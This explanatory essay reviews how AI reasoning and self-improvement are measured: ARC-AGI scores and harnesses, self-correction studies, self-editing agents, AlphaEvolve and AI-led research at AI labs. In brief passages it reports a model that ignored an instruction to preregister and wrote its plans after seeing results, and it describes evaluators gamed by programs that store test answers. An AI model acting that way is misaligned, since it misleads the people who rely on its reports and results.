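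The paper was also unpublishable. It ran to 182 pages because Fable responded to every criticism by adding an analysis and never cut anything. Mollick had asked it to preregister the study, which means publicly committing to a method before seeing the results. Fable didn't, and it wrote some of the plans after it had earlier results. Another model, acting as a reviewer, twice found problems that needed fixing. The project took less than an hour of Mollick's time, but no human had fully checked the results.

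Mollick chose the tasks and judged most of the results himself, and he had no human experts do the same work for comparison. Still, the successes are hard to dismiss as memorised answers, and a benchmark of short questions would not reveal failures like these. Fable could do nearly every step of the research but was bad at deciding which steps were worth keeping.

### From faster tasks to finished products

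The Stanford AI Index shows a similar difference between answering questions and doing research. In 2025 the best model scored 93 per cent on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 81.2 per cent for human experts. But on PaperArena, a test of research using scientific papers, the best system scored 38.8 per cent, compared with 83.5 per cent for people with doctorates. On a test of reproducing the results of astrophysics papers, the best systems scored below 20 per cent.

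A large increase in output at one stage can also lead to a much smaller increase in finished work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent.

Suppose a software release takes 100 hours of work, 36 on writing code and 64 on everything else, such as deciding what to build, testing it and fixing what breaks. If programmers now write code 2.8 times as fast, the 36 hours shrink to about 13. The release still takes about 77 hours, so the team can produce about 30 per cent more releases in the same time. Even if writing code took no time at all, the team could produce only 56 per cent more.

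The division of hours is invented, and more coding activity doesn't necessarily mean that anyone codes faster. Some of the extra code may go unused, for example. But the calculation applies to any work with several stages. Speeding up one stage helps less and less as that stage takes up a smaller part of the total time.

AI can also lengthen the other stages, because someone has to read what it produces, and plausible mistakes take longer to find than obvious ones. Mollick writes that "AI can now produce research faster than anyone can read it". His 182-page paper, for example, took him an hour of work but takes many hours to check.

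Reynolds identifies a related problem with the evidence. A company might reason that a model scores well on legal questions, so a product built on it will write good legal memos, so lawyers will catch the remaining errors, so clients will get reliable advice. These claims concern, in turn, a model's answers, a product's output, the work after a lawyer's review, and the consequences for clients. A study can support each claim separately without showing that one leads to the next. For example, lawyers who are good at finding a junior colleague's errors may be worse at finding a model's, because the model writes fluently even when it is wrong.

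Companies advertised legal research tools as free of invented facts because the tools looked up real documents before answering. When researchers tested them, the tools invented facts in response to more than 17 per cent of queries. A lawyer who can't tell which answers are affected has to check all of them, which uses up some of the time the tool saved.

In medicine, AI has brought clear gains on one task, writing notes. According to R&D World's account of the AI Index, doctors in some health systems spent up to 83 per cent less time on notes once AI drafted them from recordings of appointments. Most studies are poorly suited to showing whether AI improves patients' health. A review of more than 500 studies of clinical AI found that nearly half used exam-style questions and only 5 per cent used real clinical data.

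## Experiments with unfamiliar problems

With enough practice, a language model can solve problems without reasoning, just as the clerk who has memorised the price of 47 chairs can give it without calculating. To measure reasoning, researchers therefore need problems on which practice helps little.

Problems can be more or less unfamiliar. A bill for 53 tables has new numbers but can be calculated with the same method as other bills, while in a game with unknown rules the player has to find a method. Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency at learning new skills, designed the ARC-AGI tests so that every task has its own rule.

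### Coloured grids

Each task in ARC-AGI-1, which Chollet published in 2019, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. An unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) describes an easy example. Every input is a 3 × 3 grid with one grey cell in each row. In the output, the whole row is red if the grey cell was on the left, yellow if it was in the middle and green if it was on the right.

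A small table could hold the answers for all 27 such inputs, but it would be useless for the next task, which has a different rule. The solver also gets only a few examples before having to answer.

People find most of these tasks easy. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people tried the private tasks, which the organisers keep secret, and scored 97 and 98 per cent. Machines did badly for years. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20 per cent by searching through combinations of hand-written operations, and language models did even worse. In a comment that Willison (2024) quotes, Chollet noted that their scores took four years to rise from 0 per cent with GPT-3 to 5 per cent with GPT-4o, a much more capable model in most other ways.

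Two techniques changed this in 2024. Test-time training, which adjusts a network's weights on the examples in each task before it answers, reached 53.5 per cent in that year's contest. The second technique was step-by-step reasoning, used by OpenAI's o3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that o3 scored 75.7 per cent, and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computing. ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet and Mike Knoop set up to run the tests, took this as the first sign of fluid reasoning in a language model. However, OpenAI had trained o3 on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks, so only the rules were unfamiliar.

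ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It uses the same kind of grids, but its rules take more steps to apply. People need about 300 seconds per task on average, compared with 30 for ARC-AGI-1. The best entry in the 2025 contest scored 24 per cent, but by November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had reached 95.8 per cent.

ARC Prize doubts that scores like these come from reasoning alone. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's account of its third test, explains how a developer could raise them. A model invents puzzles in the ARC format and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct ones. After millions of such puzzles, a secret task will probably resemble one the model has practised.

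Something like this may have happened with Gemini 3 Deep Think, a Google model. The test represents colours as numbers, and the instructions didn't mention ARC or say which number stood for which colour. Yet Gemini wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, which is ARC's code. It had evidently seen a lot of ARC data, so the tasks were more familiar to it than their designer had intended, though this doesn't prove that it had practised on invented puzzles, let alone that it knew the answers.

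### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, uses simple video games instead of pairs of grids. The player sees 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player gets no explanation of what the keys do or how to win, and has to find out by acting. The first level is easy, and later levels require the player to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

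The games' designers left out letters, numbers, pictures of real objects and conventions such as green for "go", so that general knowledge would be little help. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined. Except on the introductory levels, random play must not solve a level more than once in 10,000 attempts.

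ARC Prize tested 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public. Ten people tried each game, and it qualified only if at least two of them finished every level at the first attempt. Successful attempts took a median of about eight minutes. The foundation states that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games. This is true of people collectively, but it doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all. It is also partly a result of how the games were selected, because those that too few people could finish went back to their developers.

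### Counting moves

ARC Prize scores each level by comparing how many actions the system and people needed:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

The score is the square of the ratio of human actions to system actions. If people need 10 actions and the system needs 20, it scores 25 per cent. If it needs 100, it scores 1 per cent. Squaring the ratio heavily penalises trying things at random. Under the testing procedure that ARC Prize described in April, a system would never get that 1 per cent, because the foundation stopped a run once it had used five times the human number of actions.

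The scoring rule has changed since the launch. The Decoder reported in March that the human baseline was the number of actions taken by the second-best of ten first-time players. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, as it stood in November 2026, uses the upper median for the people who completed the level. Suppose that five people finish a level in 10, 12, 15, 20 and 40 actions and a system takes 30. The system scores 16 per cent under the old rule, where the baseline is 12, and 25 per cent under the new one, where it is 15. A system that takes fewer actions than the baseline can now score up to 115 per cent on a level, but no more than 100 per cent on a whole game.

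Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 5, out of a total of 15. A system that completes only the first level, and does so as efficiently as people, gets 1/15, or 6.7 per cent. If it completes all five but always uses twice as many actions as people, it gets 25 per cent. A middling score can therefore mean that the system completed only the early levels of each game, or that it completed every level but used more actions than people.

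Even people don't usually score 100 per cent. OpenAI estimates from the records of play that the average tester scored 48 per cent on the public games, which are easier than the private ones.

This rule does not penalize thinking between moves, although that thinking costs money. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. Testers received $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved, so they cost less than $21 a game. The $5 also rewarded finishing quickly rather than saving moves, so a model that beats people on actions has used fewer moves than people whose pay did not depend on moves.

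### From half a per cent to 100

The table gives results from 2026. Most come from ARC Prize's *Results*, and the ARC-AGI-3 scores are for private games.

| Month | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | – | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 98.5% | 95.0% | 62.7% |
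| September | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.9% |
| November | Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| November | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.00% |

The March figure, which ARC Prize published in April, was the best at launch. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores for two later models, 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Opus 4.7. The leading models in November scored close to the maximum.

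About two weeks later, Claude Opus 5 scored almost four times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder reported that Anthropic had not explained the gain, that special training was a plausible cause, and that independent tests suggested narrower gains.

Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, would have looked like one of the best reasoners in the world on the first test alone. It solves 96.5 per cent of the ARC-AGI-1 grids and 81.7 per cent of the harder grids, but it makes almost no progress in the games. The scores are equally compatible with two explanations. Inferring a rule from examples on a page and finding one by experiment may be different abilities, or the developers may have trained the model for the grids but not the games.

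### Weak reasoning or missing memory

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, which puzzled OpenAI because the model had beaten the video game Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to the harness used to run the model.

The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes about them, but not the plans behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. A picture of the game has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the record holds at most 42 pictures. One level of a public game takes people about 50 actions. A model could therefore lose access to the start of a level before finishing it, along with the earlier levels where it had learned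 how the game worked.

OpenAI changed both settings, keeping the reasoning and summarising the record when it grew too long instead of cutting it off. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model wrote a sixth as much text. This score isn't comparable with the official 7.8 per cent, which comes from the harder private games.

ARC Prize replied, according to The Decoder, that it uses a standard set-up without provider-specific settings so that comparisons are fair. It had argued earlier that a truly general system shouldn't need outside help with a new task. But it had also predicted that the best general ideas for harnesses would become part of the models' own services, as step-by-step reasoning had. Keeping one's earlier thoughts is surely such an idea, because it gives the model no information about the games and every human tester could do it.

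By September ARC Prize was using two harnesses. With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves its reasoning and condenses long records, much as OpenAI had proposed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for both at several levels of reasoning effort, which is how much the model thinks before it acts:

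| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Extra thinking raised the score by 24 points when the model had only its notes, but made almost no difference when it kept its reasoning. With only its notes, the model probably spent much of its effort rederiving what it had worked out a few moves earlier.

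Missing memory therefore accounts for much, but not all, of the low scores. Even with its reasoning kept, GPT-5.6 Sol scored below OpenAI's estimate for the average tester. GPT-6 Astra, with only its notes, scored 62.7 per cent on the private games, compared with 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol under a similar restriction. The later model was better at learning a game, writing useful notes, or both. ARC Prize observed that Astra described each game's workings as logical rules and made up its own shorthand to keep track of them.

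At GPT-6 Astra's medium setting, the harness changed the score by 60 points, more than the difference between many models. ARC Prize does not name the harness for each score in its general list of results. It lists GPT-6 at 99.95 per cent, which matches the Provider Adapter run, so the other scores near 100 may also depend on the model keeping its reasoning.

### Help that doesn't carry over

A harness can also contain strategies for particular games, in which case a high score reflects the knowledge of the people who wrote the harness. ARC Prize demonstrated this by putting as much human knowledge of the games as possible into its Human Intelligence Harness. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists the harness at 95.3 per cent on the public games.

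Other cases are harder to judge. A team at Duke University built a harness that let a model write small programs to search and rearrange the record of its own moves. The team had three public games to work with, and its system solved all three in about as many actions as people took. ARC Prize tried the harness on the other public games, which the team hadn't seen. On a variant of a game called TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0 per cent without the harness and 97.1 per cent with it. On another game, BP35, it scored 0 per cent with or without the harness.

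ARC Prize concludes that success on games the builders have seen doesn't carry over to games they haven't. The example supports this less well than it seems, because TR87 was not one of the three games the team had. The harness apparently did carry over to one unseen game, though it failed completely on another. The model's score of 97.1 per cent shows that it could read the screen and play well with the right support, but given the 0 per cent, that success is not a sound basis for predicting its score on the next game.

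### One rule, five uses

Someone who has understood the task with the grey cells can do more than colour in another grid. Beger, Yi and Mitchell tested whether models can too. For each of the 400 public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1, they asked a model to use the rule in five further ways. With the grey cells, the model would have to

- write a program that colours the rows
- judge which of five pairs of grids follow the rule
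- make up a new pair
- repair a faulty pair without changing too much
- work backwards from the coloured rows to the grey cells.

They tested five models from early 2026, mostly with little reasoning effort. The models solved 63 to 89 per cent of the tasks on the ordinary test, but succeeded at all five other uses on only 21 to 58 per cent. The ranking also changed: Kimi K2.5 scored lowest on the ordinary test, with 63.4 per cent to MiniMax M2.5's 72.9, but succeeded at all five other uses on 38.6 per cent of the tasks, nearly twice as many as M2.5.

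Beger and colleagues point out that part of the drop is arithmetic. If a model had an 85 per cent chance of success on each use, independently, it would pass all five only 0.85⁵, or 44 per cent, of the time. To find out whether the variety of uses matters, they retested GPT-5.4 on 20 tasks where it had passed everything. Trying five different uses once each exposed a failure in 25.5 per cent of trials, compared with 20.2 per cent for trying a single use five times. This difference is small, and it nearly disappears when the task of making up a new pair is excluded (15.0 against 14.4 per cent). Most of these failures therefore look like unreliability, which any kind of repetition would reveal, rather than an inability to transfer a rule from one use to another.

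Beger and colleagues put more weight on contradictions. Sometimes a model wrote a correct program for the rule but gave a wrong answer in one of the other uses. These wrong answers agreed with the model's own program only 21.1 per cent of the time. A low figure is almost inevitable, because a program that follows the rule will nearly always disagree with an answer that breaks it. Each question also came in a new conversation, in which the model couldn't see the program and had to infer the rule again from the examples. GPT-5.4 passed all five uses on 185 tasks in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 of those tasks were the same, so it evidently didn't infer the right rule, or apply it correctly, every time.

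The models did worse on new puzzles. Beger and colleagues made 50 tasks that no developer had seen, and each model passed all five uses on only 1 to 8 per cent of them. The programs were correct for only 6 to 25 per cent of the tasks. Familiarity with the public tasks could explain the difference, since OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly trained models on them. But the team estimated that the new tasks were also harder, and although two or three of its members checked each one, that can't replace tests on ordinary people. Nobody has measured how often a person who solves such a puzzle can use its rule in all five ways. The study also doesn't cover the models that scored near 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3.

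### A thousand correct moves

A model can also fail a reasoning test because the answer is too long to write without a mistake. A dispute over this began in June 2025, when Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested reasoning systems on four kinds of puzzle whose difficulty they could gradually increase. Models without step-by-step reasoning did as well or better on the easiest versions. The reasoning systems did better on harder ones, but both kinds of model failed completely beyond a certain puzzle size. Near that size, the reasoning systems also began to produce less reasoning, although they had room for more.

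One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of disks of different sizes on one of three pegs. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, one moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then moves the n − 1 back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one:

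M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1

The Tower of Hanoi takes at least 31 moves with five disks and 1,023 with ten, but the method is the same. Finding the method takes reasoning, at least for someone who has never seen it, while carrying it out is calculation. If a model gets each move right 99 per cent of the time, independently, it completes five disks 73 per cent of the time and ten disks about once in 29,000 attempts. With 99.9 per cent accuracy, it completes ten disks 36 per cent of the time. Near-total failure on ten disks is therefore what one would expect from a model that knows the method but gets one move in a hundred wrong.

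Shojaee and colleagues found that the models did no better when the instructions included the method, and they saw this as a further sign of weak reasoning. A failure of execution would explain the result at least as well, because someone who already knows the method gains nothing from reading it.

Alex Lawsen made other objections in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). He argued that the models had run out of room to write their answers, and that some had written that they were stopping to keep the list short. When he asked models for a program that would print the moves for 15 disks, they could write one. He also noticed that some of the river-crossing puzzles, another of the four kinds, had no solution. In these puzzles, pairs of people have to cross a river under rules about who may be left with whom, and six or more pairs can't do it in a boat for three. The Apple team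 had counted the models' answers to the unsolvable puzzles as failures.

Including unsolvable puzzles was a plain mistake. The argument that the models lacked room to write out their answers is weaker for the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks. The solution takes 1,023 moves, or about 10,000 tokens at about ten tokens a move, and the models could write up to 64,000. Writing a program that solves the puzzle is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses and a model could recall the solution without working it out.

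Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed to get three pairs across the river, which takes 11, so length can't explain that failure either. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that larger river-crossing puzzles are rare on the internet. If so, familiarity mattered more than the length of the answer, and the Tower of Hanoi was a poor choice for a test of reasoning. All these models are from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence of how later ones would do.

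### Once developers know the format

Of the 135 games in ARC-AGI-3, 110 are private, and ARC Prize deliberately made them different from the 25 public ones. A model that scores near 100 per cent is therefore very unlikely to be repeating stored solutions. It could still have had long practice at similar games, because a developer can invent thousands of small games with a grid, a few keys and no instructions, and train a model to explore them.

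Developers had time to do so, because ARC Prize released three preview games in July 2025, eight months before the launch, and ran a contest on three hidden ones. The winner scored 12.58 per cent with a small network that learned which actions would change the picture and used this to search more efficiently. The games and the scoring were different then, so the figure isn't comparable with later ones. Still, this narrow system won with no attempt to work out the goal, so a low but respectable score can evidently come from something much simpler than reasoning.

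A high score is meaningful even after practice. People also bring experience to the tests, often including years of video games, and a model that works out a new game in as few moves as a person has learned something new, whatever its training. But Chollet's measure divides by experience, and only the developers know how much experience a model got in training. Two models with the same score could therefore differ enormously in intelligence as he defines it. The scores also don't measure lasting learning, because the notes a model makes during a game are used only in that game.

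The first results on a new format are the least affected by practice, though in 2026 the harness badly affected them. Later results come from better conditions and better-prepared models. To avoid both problems, an experiment would keep the format and the tasks secret, let each model remember its own reasoning, and test each model only once. A format stops being secret once its test becomes famous, and a company that sells access to a model sees the questions outsiders send to that model.

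Some real tasks are unfamiliar in a way that no game with a winning position can reproduce. GPT-6.2 scored 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, where it had to discover the goal of each game. Yet thezvi writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a commentary on the Astra version of the model, that it solves extremely hard problems but finds it extremely hard to work out what its user wanted. This is one writer's judgement, and users disagree, but the difference is plausible. A game moves on to the next level when the player finds the right goal, whereas a user who wanted something else may say so only after the work is finished, if at all.

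## Measurements of self-improvement

Self-improvement means a lasting gain in performance that the system itself produces. A model's gain from working out an ARC-AGI-3 game doesn't last, because its notes are kept only until the game ends. It would have to work out the same game again, whereas a person would play better the second time. Deep Blue's gain between its two matches with Kasparov doesn't qualify, because IBM's engineers produced it. AlphaZero's self-play comes closer, since its practice games changed its weights, although its developers had designed the whole procedure.

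People use "self-improvement" to mean at least four things: correcting an answer during one attempt, keeping the lessons of one task for later ones, changing one's own code or training, and doing the research that leads to a successor. A clerk who sees that a bill of £16,920 is absurd and redoes the sum has corrected an answer. If she is quicker next week, she has also kept a lesson for later. She can do both without being able to edit her own brain, and a program that can edit its own code may still be bad at noticing a wrong total, so each ability needs its own evidence.

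### Correcting an answer

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models could find their own mistakes. A model answered a question, reviewed its answer and wrote feedback, then answered the question again with the feedback included in the prompt. One of the tests was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems.

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
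|---|---|---|
| First answer | 75.9% | 95.5% |
| After one review | 75.1% | 91.5% |
| After two reviews | 74.7% | 89.0% |
| Reviewing only wrong answers | 84.3% | 97.5% |

GPT-4 tried 200 of the problems, so its right answers fell from 191 to 178. For the last row, the researchers compared each answer with the correct one and stopped asking for revisions once the model was right. Some earlier reports of successful self-correction had relied on this method. It can't lower the score, because the model is never asked to reconsider a right answer. But it requires already having the correct answers, so there is little need for the model to find them.

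The scores fell because the models spoiled more right answers than they repaired wrong ones. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models could not judge whether their own reasoning was correct. A simple calculation shows how good that judgement has to be. Suppose a share a of the first answers is right, and a review repairs a wrong answer with probability p and spoils a right one with probability q. Reviewing raises the score only if

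(1 − a) × p > a × q

Checking its own answers makes GPT-3.5 more accurate only if p, the chance that it corrects a wrong answer, is more than about three times q, the chance that it changes a right answer to a wrong one. For GPT-4, which gets 95.5 per cent of answers right before checking, p must be more than 21 times q. A good model can therefore correct many of its errors and still become less accurate by checking, if it sometimes changes a right answer to a wrong one.

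Huang and colleagues also had three copies of GPT-3.5 criticise one another's answers. The debate used nine responses in total and scored 83.0 per cent on GSM8K, while taking the most common of nine separate answers scored 88.2 per cent. The benefit of the debate therefore probably came from having several answers rather than from the criticism.

Developers have since trained many models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. This training can strengthen steps such as rechecking and correcting a calculation. Because the outside check happens during training, the model may not need one while it answers. The 2023 scores are therefore poor evidence about the reasoning systems of 2026.

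In programming, a model also gets outside feedback, because it can run its code and read the error messages. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude's success rate on the company's most open-ended programming tasks reached 76 per cent in May 2026, a rise of 50 percentage points in six months. A session counted as a success only if Claude clearly completed the task without needing corrections. Claude itself judged the sessions, and the figure doesn't show how often it made a mistake and then fixed it.

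Models may still fail to find their own mistakes when no program can check the work. When Mollick had Claude Fable 5.2 build a literature course, the model fixed each fault within minutes of being told about it but found none by itself. He tried this with only one course, and he wasn't sure whether his own instructions were to blame.

### Notes and weights

A system that corrects one bill will not do better on the next unless it saves what it learned. It can write notes, which the harness stores and later adds to the model's input, or it can change the model's weights.

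Suppose a model has one weight, w, and predicts that a bill is w times the number of items. After it practises on chairs at £36, w is 36. If it then practises only on tables at £50, w becomes 50, and it predicts a bill of £2,350 for 47 chairs. A note listing "chairs £36, tables £50" would have kept both prices.

A real network has billions of weights and can store answers about both tables and chairs. But adjusting the weights to reduce errors on tables does not in itself keep the answers about chairs correct. Developers can mix old examples with the new ones, which works but makes each update require more computation.

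Notes also take up room in the input, and the model has to find the right one and read it again every time. But a note that records a method, such as "multiply by 40 and subtract", can help with many bills, so a lasting improvement that transfers to other tasks does not require a change in the weights.

An experiment can show where an improvement is stored. A researcher would test a system, let it work for a month, and test it again in a new session on repeated, related and unrelated tasks. An identical copy that had done no work would take the same tests. The researcher would then delete the system's notes and repeat the tests. If the score fell back to its old level, the whole gain had been in the notes. The unrelated tasks would show whether the system had lost any older skills.

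Scores on existing tests don't separate these possibilities as clearly. GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, but that doesn't show how much notes or further training could have helped. GPT-6 Astra scored higher on ARC-AGI-3 when it kept its reasoning, but the gain lasted only for one game and involved no change to its weights. Test-time training does change the weights, but only for one puzzle at a time.

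Some agents (language models with a harness that lets them act) store tools, which are small programs. An agent can run a tool instead of reading a note and working out again what to do. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which repairs software and adds to its own tools as it works. Writing a tool is already a way for a system to change its own code.

### A program that edits itself

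In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the "Gödel machine", a program that could rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving mathematically that the change would help. Such a proof is usually impossible for an agent built on a language model.

The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces the proof with a test. According to *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), it keeps an archive of coding agents. In each round, it can pick any agent in the archive as a parent, which edits its own code to produce a new agent. The system tests the new agent and adds it to the archive if it is good enough. The designers count self-editing as a coding task, so an agent that becomes better at coding should also become better at improving itself.

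The archive matters because a change that doesn't help at once can still be useful later. Suppose an agent solves 40 per cent of its test tasks and has two children. One solves 42 per cent, and the other solves 35 per cent because it has written a tool for searching code but uses it badly. If a child of the weaker agent learned to use the tool and reached 55 per cent, a system that kept only its best agent would never have found that grandchild. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* explains that a successor to the archive-based system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, evaluates an agent by its whole line of descendants, so the 55 per cent would count in the weaker child's favour.

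The program improves the code around the language model, not the model's weights. The rules for maintaining the archive and choosing parents are also fixed, so the program can't improve how it searches for improvements. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can also edit the procedure for making changes, and reports that they achieved gains in more than one field.

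All of these systems depend on a test that somebody else supplied. Test scores depend partly on luck, so a system that tries many changes and keeps the one with the highest score selects for luck as well as ability. Suppose that 50 new agents are all exactly as good as their parent, and each has an even chance of solving any of 100 tasks. The best of the 50 will probably score about 61, which looks like an improvement of 11 points. Measuring how much of a gain is real requires fresh tasks, but even then the result doesn't establish whether the tasks were worth getting better at.

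### AlphaEvolve and its evaluator

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses a similar loop to improve programs other than itself. A person describes the problem, supplies a simple program that solves it, and writes an evaluator, which is a program that scores solutions. The search then runs automatically. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this search with natural selection: a language model alters some of the better programs found so far, and the evaluator's scores determine which survive.

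*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes in more detail how AlphaEvolve compiles, scores and ranks each altered program, then returns only the top-ranking correct ones to the database as starting points. To keep the programs varied, AlphaEvolve can divide them into separate populations or keep the best program of each type, such as the best short one and the best long one.

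The evaluator largely determines what the loop achieves. Suppose someone wants a fast multiplication program and writes an evaluator that tests 100 products. A program that stores those 100 answers would pass every test very quickly and rank first, even though it couldn't multiply anything else. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering constraints they had not stated at the start and finding scoring methods that led to valid solutions.

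*Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists some of the problems researchers have applied AlphaEvolve to: scheduling work in data centres, designing circuits, improving compiler-generated code, and speeding up the small programs that multiply matrices (grids of numbers). Language models spend most of their computing time on matrix multiplication, so a faster program for it makes the next model cheaper to train. That model could then write better programs inside AlphaEvolve. This feedback loop is real but indirect, and people still have to train the next model.

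### AI that does AI research

Training a better model involves choosing what to try, writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results. AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of this work their models do.

Anthropic tests each new model on the same task, which is to make code for training a small AI model run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the 52-fold figure is not a real-world training speed-up, because it depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves.

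A harder version of the task shows how important the starting code is. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model quickly, people have made 82 successive improvements for a total speed-up of 33-fold, or about 4 per cent each. The Decoder reports that METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, gave six models the code that held the record in March 2026 and let each spend up to $10,000. The models made only small contributions. METR estimated, very roughly, that each further 1 per cent improvement takes people 16 hours of work, at a cost of about $2,500.

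The difference between the two tests is consistent with *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026), which compares a coding agent to a robot that helps people pick apples. A robot that can reach only the lower branches is very useful in a fresh orchard, but much less useful after people have picked the low fruit. Similarly, the same coding agent can look superhuman on untouched code but add little to code that experts have already improved 78 times.

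Anthropic also let agents run an open-ended research project on whether a weak model can supervise a strong one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak model's performance and what the strong model could achieve with correct answers to learn from. If those were 60 and 80 per cent on a test, a strong model that reached 70 per cent under weak supervision would have closed half the gap. Two researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week, and the agents closed 97 per cent in 800 combined hours for about $18,000. However, the agents worked roughly ten times as many hours, and people had chosen the problem and the scoring rule. The method the agents found did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

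Choosing what to do next in research is harder to test. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do. Another copy of Claude, which knew how things had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice in 64 per cent of cases, compared with 51 per cent for the best model of November 2025. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. If the 64 and 20 per cent figures held generally for Mythos Preview, researchers would have to choose badly at about two-thirds of such moments for its suggestions to be preferred as often as theirs.

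By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic added to its main codebase, and a typical engineer was adding eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that Mythos Preview let them produce four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

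In September 2026 the company published a broader measure. It rates research work from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI does everything without a person. At AL4 the AI "leads", which means that it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, reports that AL4 work rose from less than 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Anthropic derived the ratings from internal records, including messages on Slack, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

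The index counts how much work passes a threshold, so a rise from 1 to 26 per cent does not mean that Claude became 26 times as good at research. If the amount of each task that Claude could do followed a bell curve, the rise would require an average gain of 1.7 standard deviations. Another 0.6 standard deviations would bring the index to 50 per cent, so it could keep rising quickly even if Claude's progress slowed.

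In the same month, OpenAI reported a milestone of its own in *Research acceleration* (2026). The company says that, by its own measurements, it has an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August, OpenAI's agents put in 3.1 workdays for every workday of its research staff. But over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The definition of an intern allows for human direction, so this doesn't contradict OpenAI's claim, but it makes the milestone weak evidence that the system can work independently.

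High-level planning was still a very small part of what OpenAI's agents wrote. OpenAI's researchers were running more experiments than at any time since January 2025, though the company also had much more computing power. OpenAI expects the overall pace of research to rise less than these figures, because tasks that are hard to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' time.

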